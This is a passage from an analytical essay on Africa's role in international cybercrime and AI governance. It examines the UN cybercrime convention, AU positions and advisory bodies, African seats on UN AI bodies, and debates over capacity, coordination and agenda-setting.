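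Five of the seven large states that had stayed out of Malabo (Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa) signed the UN convention on the first day. This makes it less likely that a lack of capacity kept them out of Malabo, since the UN treaty also requires trained investigators and cooperation with foreign requests for evidence. But signing commits them to little, and they have yet to show that they will ratify.

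### The Common African Position

In January 2024, during the cybercrime talks, the AU adopted the Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Unlike the cybercrime convention, which deals with offenders and evidence, it deals with how states should treat one another. Chatham House described it as an African restatement of traditional rules of international law, in which AU members affirmed their duty to follow those rules online. Ifeanyi-Ajufo told the UN Security Council that it was the first regional position on the subject and the first position document to include a section on capacity building.

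In this document, African governments set out their own view and brought one of their main concerns into a debate that is usually about sovereignty and the use of force. It is the best evidence in Ifeanyi-Ajufo's account against treating Africa only as a rule-taker. It was also much easier to agree on than a treaty, because no parliament has to ratify it and it does not oblige any government to set up a regulator. In the same speech, she spoke of "a seeming lack of awareness" of some duties under international law, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. If officials do not know these duties, a shared document will change little until somebody trains them.

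### Shutdowns, votes and drafting

Ifeanyi-Ajufo blames African governments for many of these problems. In her July 2023 article for general readers, she judged that they were doing "not very well" at cyber governance, and cited recent internet shutdowns in Senegal, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Nigeria. She told the Security Council that states use cybersecurity as a pretext for shutdowns, which have also kept humanitarian workers from doing their jobs in conflicts. In the Oxford interview she described a tendency towards "cyber-militarisation", in which governments treat cybersecurity as national security and neglect internet users, and gave Nigeria's ban on Twitter in 2021 and 2022 as one example. She also criticised the African Union for its silence.

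Her 2023 article connects the shutdowns with digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, infrastructure and digital rules within its territory. She wrote that many Africans, because of colonial history, suspect that offers of digital cooperation are a new form of domination, and that governments increasingly insist on their own terms. She took this suspicion seriously, but she thought that governments misused the idea of sovereignty when they blocked the internet, and that states with weak institutions would gain more from working with others. She attributed the shutdowns to a misunderstanding of cyber governance, which seems generous, since a government that cuts off the internet before an election may understand very well what it is doing.

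Ifeanyi-Ajufo's own evidence suggests that exclusion alone doesn't explain Africa's position. African governments helped to start the UN talks against Western wishes, chaired them and argued for the offences they wanted. In the abstract of a 2025 chapter with F. Olagunju, she describes African countries as "proactively utilising their independence and authority" to develop their own political strategies. Foreign models also don't explain everything that is wrong with African cyber laws. In 2020 a regional court ruled that parts of Nigeria's Cybercrime Act could restrict free expression and privacy. The act also covers a wider range of offences than the UN convention.

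One can reply on her behalf that voting to create the committee is not the same as drafting the treaty. Her 2023 article says that Africa lacks trained cyber diplomats. The attendance figures also support this reply, since about 30 African governments voted to create the committee but only 25 came to its first session. A delegation that first appears at the sixth session has missed much of the bargaining over the wording. Several small missions could share one good drafter, but only if their governments first agreed on what they wanted. The reply is convincing for small states but less so for Egypt and Nigeria, which helped to run the committee and had lawyers who could propose new offences.

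In January 2027 a UN meeting will consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol to the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China wants to make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI. Russia has proposed a much longer list, which includes the criminal use of AI and "extremism". Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap, and the EU and its members want any new offences to be narrow. According to Ifeanyi-Ajufo's slides, many African governments worry about hate speech, online defamation and disinformation and would prefer a wider range of offences, so some may well support China or Russia. If they do, AI rules proposed by China or Russia could enter African law because African governments wanted them.

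## African participation in AI bodies since 2024

On 13 June 2024, a week before Ifeanyi-Ajufo addressed the UN Security Council, the AU's Peace and Security Council held its first meeting on AI and asked the AU Commission to study how AI affects peace, democracy and development in Africa. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the think tank Amani Africa, the AU council also wanted a "multidisciplinary Advisory Group" and options for governing AI across the continent, including its military uses, with a report every six months.

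This led to AI-PSG, the African Union's advisory group on AI and its effects on peace, security and governance. Amani Africa reported in March 2025 that experts from Africa's five regions joined AU officials, a UN technology office and a network of think tanks at the group's first meeting on 6 March. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reports that the group has nine members. Itodo, who chairs the group, runs the Nigerian civic organisation Yiaga Africa and had spoken at the June 2024 meeting, according to UNOAU's *1214th Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*.

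The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* lists a broad remit for the group's nine members: peacebuilding, democratic processes, cybersecurity, early warning of conflict, misinformation and the ethics of military AI. Members serve a renewable four-year term and can only advise on these subjects. The group may be most useful on weapons, since Tombe and Kilungu report that African policymakers worry about autonomous weapons but mostly debate them in private.

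The group's main task so far has been to prepare a Common African Position on AI, which the Council said in June 2024 it wanted quickly. Members discussed it in Nairobi in December 2025 and were still preparing it in April 2026. The Council's two ministerial meetings on AI took place thirteen months apart, so the group seems to have fallen behind on its six-monthly reports, although it may have reported in private.

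Ifeanyi-Ajufo joined AI-PSG as technical adviser a month before the Nairobi meeting. EU Cyber Direct's *Launch of the EU:CD Fellowship 2026* also names her as a fellow, in a programme focused on cooperation between regions. But there is no known published report by AI-PSG, and no known statement by her about AI summits, the UN's AI bodies or AI standards, whether for the group, as a fellow or at Chatham House. Her complaint that Africa lacks a common voice is about talks on cyberspace. Whether Africa is underrepresented in AI governance is a separate question, which we can begin to answer by counting African participants in AI bodies.

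### Counting African seats

In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, UN members committed to creating two AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and civil society.

Eight of the panel's 40 experts (20 per cent) are African. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their countries as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. According to Geness (2026), in *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator*, Africa has 28 per cent of the UN's members (54 of 193) and roughly a fifth of the world's people. Its share of the panel therefore matches its share of the population, but is about three seats short of its share of UN members.

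Neither measure is obviously right for a body of scientists. India has nearly as many people as Africa but only one seat. Munga and Quansah (2025) report in *Understanding Africa’s AI Governance Landscape* that participants at a ministerial meeting in Kigali put Africa's share of the world's AI talent at 3 per cent. A panel that matched that share would have one African member, so the UN has evidently made an effort to appoint more.

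Four of the eight African members work at universities outside Africa, in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, which makes the count look less generous. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a Senegalese scientist at Princeton adds little to the staff that a ministry in Dakar can call on. The panel's co-chairs come from Canada and the Philippines. Members serve until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, so the balance is unlikely to change soon.

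Figures for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, are less precise. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states took part, but the UN's own figure is probably better. That figure has no regional breakdown. If every delegation came from a UN member, 30 members were absent and between 24 and 54 African states attended, making up 15 to 33 per cent of the delegations. This range rules out a near-absence of African states but is too wide to show whether Africa had a proportionate share.

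The Dialogue's co-chairs were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* treats the choice of two small countries as a move away from the Western states that usually dominate. It was a modest move, since Estonia belongs to the EU and NATO.

Even a full list of participants would need interpretation. Geness, an executive of the German software company SAP, travelled from Johannesburg at the UN's invitation to argue for a larger African role, and could be counted under either Africa or European industry.

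The comparison cannot include the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 or SC 42, the joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC that writes international AI standards, because reliable figures on African participation are lacking for both. Membership alone would be a weak measure of influence in SC 42. National standards bodies join and vote, but individual experts draft the text, and they usually need an employer to pay for their time.

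African participation in summits depends in large part on whom the host invites. According to Brookings, France brought five partner countries, including Kenya and Egypt, into its summit discussions in the summer of 2026.

### Who sets the agenda

*Learning from the Just AI Conference*, a set of answers from the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, objects to counts of this kind. It argues that people often measure inclusion by representation, when the power to set the agenda matters more. Whoever sets the agenda decides which subjects get a session and which question a draft is meant to answer. Delegates who arrive afterwards can dispute the draft's answer, but they will find it much harder to change the question.

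The think tank's example is the political economy of AI, meaning who profits from it, how concentrated the market is and whether African countries can build their own industries. This topic received sustained attention at the African conference but had no explicit place among the Geneva Dialogue's four themes. The complaint is a little unfair, because Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* includes AI's economic implications in the first theme. Still, a session on economic implications can easily leave out the question of why so few companies own the leading models.

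Capacity building had its own theme at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs' summary also lists AI divides, capacity and infrastructure among the recurring subjects, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Developing countries' concerns therefore reached the agenda on the point that matters most to Ifeanyi-Ajufo, although the summary does not oblige anyone to fund facilities such as laboratories.

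Concern about capacity also extends beyond Africa. According to *The Guardian*, as cited by Geness, the scientific panel warned that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the specialists to govern the most powerful systems. Song Haitao, one of the panel's Chinese members and the head of an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Dialogue that Global South countries generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a report by China's state news agency (王 and 陈, 2026). Song also praised China's efforts to fill the gap. If rich countries also struggle to examine these systems, African regulators are further behind on a task that hardly anyone has mastered.

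The summit in India also had mixed results. Research ICT Africa credits it with making developing countries more visible and moving discussion towards development and wider access to AI. But academics and civil society groups still had limited influence over the agenda and the decisions. India's government had its own reasons to want the shift, so African participants may have benefited from its priorities more than they changed them.

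The G20, the forum of large economies that South Africa chaired in 2025, provides a better example. South Africa and the AU got the principle of ubuntu, often translated as "I am because we are", into the leaders' declaration, according to ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*. This was real influence over the text, but the principle was easy for the other members to accept. Seeking a promise to share computing power would have been a harder test of that influence.

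Research ICT Africa's remedy is to record how each contribution changes the outcome. This could start with the Global Center on AI Governance's submission. *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asked the Dialogue to set up a separate appraisal for each region, using evidence gathered by the scientific panel. The UN could show whether this request influenced any appraisal for Africa in a later panel report, or explain why there was none.

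A government's seat on an AI body may also do little for the people whom AI harms. Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images during Kenya's tax protests in June 2024. They accuse the government of using AI to promote its tax bill and of ordering an internet shutdown. A Kenyan diplomat in Geneva represents that government, so Kenyans who want limits on its use of AI would need someone else to represent them.

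### Fragmentation and implementation at home

Some African writers think the problem is fragmentation rather than exclusion. In *AI rules are being written now*, Zaaiman, secretary general of a confederation of African technology associations, argues that Africa is "not absent" from AI governance. Several governments have their own policies but do not coordinate them enough to present a continental position. The likely result is "passive alignment", in which African states adopt standards they did not help to shape.

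Ademola, the Nigerian cybersecurity professor, said in a speech reported by Ghana News Agency, "Fifty-five national strategies cannot negotiate with the G20. A continental bloc can." The number is rhetorical, since Munga and Quansah found only 15 national AI strategies and policies in September 2025. The AU has been a member of the G20 since 2023, so the bloc Ademola wants already has a seat there but needs an agreed negotiating position.

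The most detailed criticism, in Yilma and Wodajo's *Strategy as Governance* (2025), concerns the AU's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. African ministers had first called for a working group on AI in 2019, but most of the drafting took place between April and July 2024, while governments in New York were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion text would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the AU wrote the strategy mainly to influence the UN, and only secondarily to govern AI in Africa.

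Yilma and Wodajo think this haste left African governments without a clear model, so those governments will look for one abroad. The strategy encourages this by listing, among its examples of good practice, the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill that had not become law and a British regulation that the government had not formally introduced. Ethiopia's draft AI law largely follows the EU's approach of sorting systems by risk. When Yilma and Wodajo wrote, only Ethiopia and Morocco had publicly begun work on AI legislation.

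Their criticism of the drafting is persuasive, but the AU had a reason to hurry. A better strategy would have been little use in New York after the negotiations had ended. They also doubt that the effort succeeded. The compact's main results on AI were the panel and the Dialogue, which left hardly any room for a distinctively African position.

The AU's institutions have added to the fragmentation. Its development agency published a separate AI roadmap in February 2025. Two months later, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali that announced an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion fund, whose details had not emerged by that September. They also backed an African scientific panel with much the same role as the UN's. The Peace and Security Council has called for an African charter on AI as well as the common position. Foreign negotiators may not know which of these bodies represents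 Africa, and Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn that so many initiatives may produce incoherent policy.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo would probably accept much of this, judging by her work on cyberspace. She too criticises copied laws and the lack of a common position, and she blames African governments as well as outsiders. Ademola says that Africa lacks the means to implement its plans, which she calls a lack of capacity. She and Zaaiman may disagree about where to begin. Governments that follow Zaaiman could coordinate now, with the negotiators they have. Ifeanyi-Ajufo argues for regional capacity building, which implies that an agreed position will change little until states have the people and equipment to apply it.

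There is evidence for both. Research ICT Africa reports a growing tendency to treat data protection authorities as AI regulators, although these offices are already overstretched and their mandates mostly cover only personal data. A common position would not give them more staff. But AI-PSG has had experts since March 2025 and the position was still unfinished a year later, so more training does not seem the obvious solution to that delay.

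### American policy and the AU's strategy

Even with better coordination, African countries would still be negotiating over technology that companies outside Africa control. Many of the leading developers are American, and the United States is pushing for market-led governance of AI. iAfrica, summarising a report on Africa, Europe and AI rules, cites a presidential order of July 2025 as an example of this push.

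This policy lowers the value of a UN seat less than one might expect, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue could bind companies anyway. The policy does make their conclusions unlikely to lead to a treaty that applies to American developers at home. The panel's findings can still help a government decide which systems to buy or restrict. The panel may also know more about the industry than most African regulators do, because at least four of its members work for American technology companies. One of them, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

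African governments can also look to China. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, describes the two powers as competing for influence on the continent and taking different approaches to building AI capacity there. The rivalry may give African governments some bargaining power, or only a choice of whom to depend on. Song recommended open-source AI to the Global South for building systems that suit local needs. Open-source models would also help with oversight, because a university or regulator can download and test them without asking the developer for access.

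The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the African Union (AU) lists 15 areas for action, of which participation in global AI governance is the fourteenth. Most of the others concern work within Africa, such as training, data, computing power, public services and research, which has the advantage of not needing consent from abroad. The AU also called for a five-year implementation plan and new ways to raise money. These are sensible priorities for a continent with about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the strategy binds no government. On technical standards, its summary refers to "adoption and implementation", which means following rules that others make.

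National law could do more. A company that sells an AI system in Ghana must obey Ghanaian law whatever the US government's position on regulation, although it may prefer to leave a small market rather than change its product. Common rules across many African countries would make leaving more expensive. But these countries would have less leverage than Africa's share of the world's population suggests, because companies care about how much customers spend.

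Ademola wants governments to write African values into their procurement rules. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a diagnostic system unless the supplier tested it on local patients and let outside auditors examine it. The ministry could do this without a treaty or the approval of the United States, but it would need officials who could tell whether the supplier had tested the system properly.
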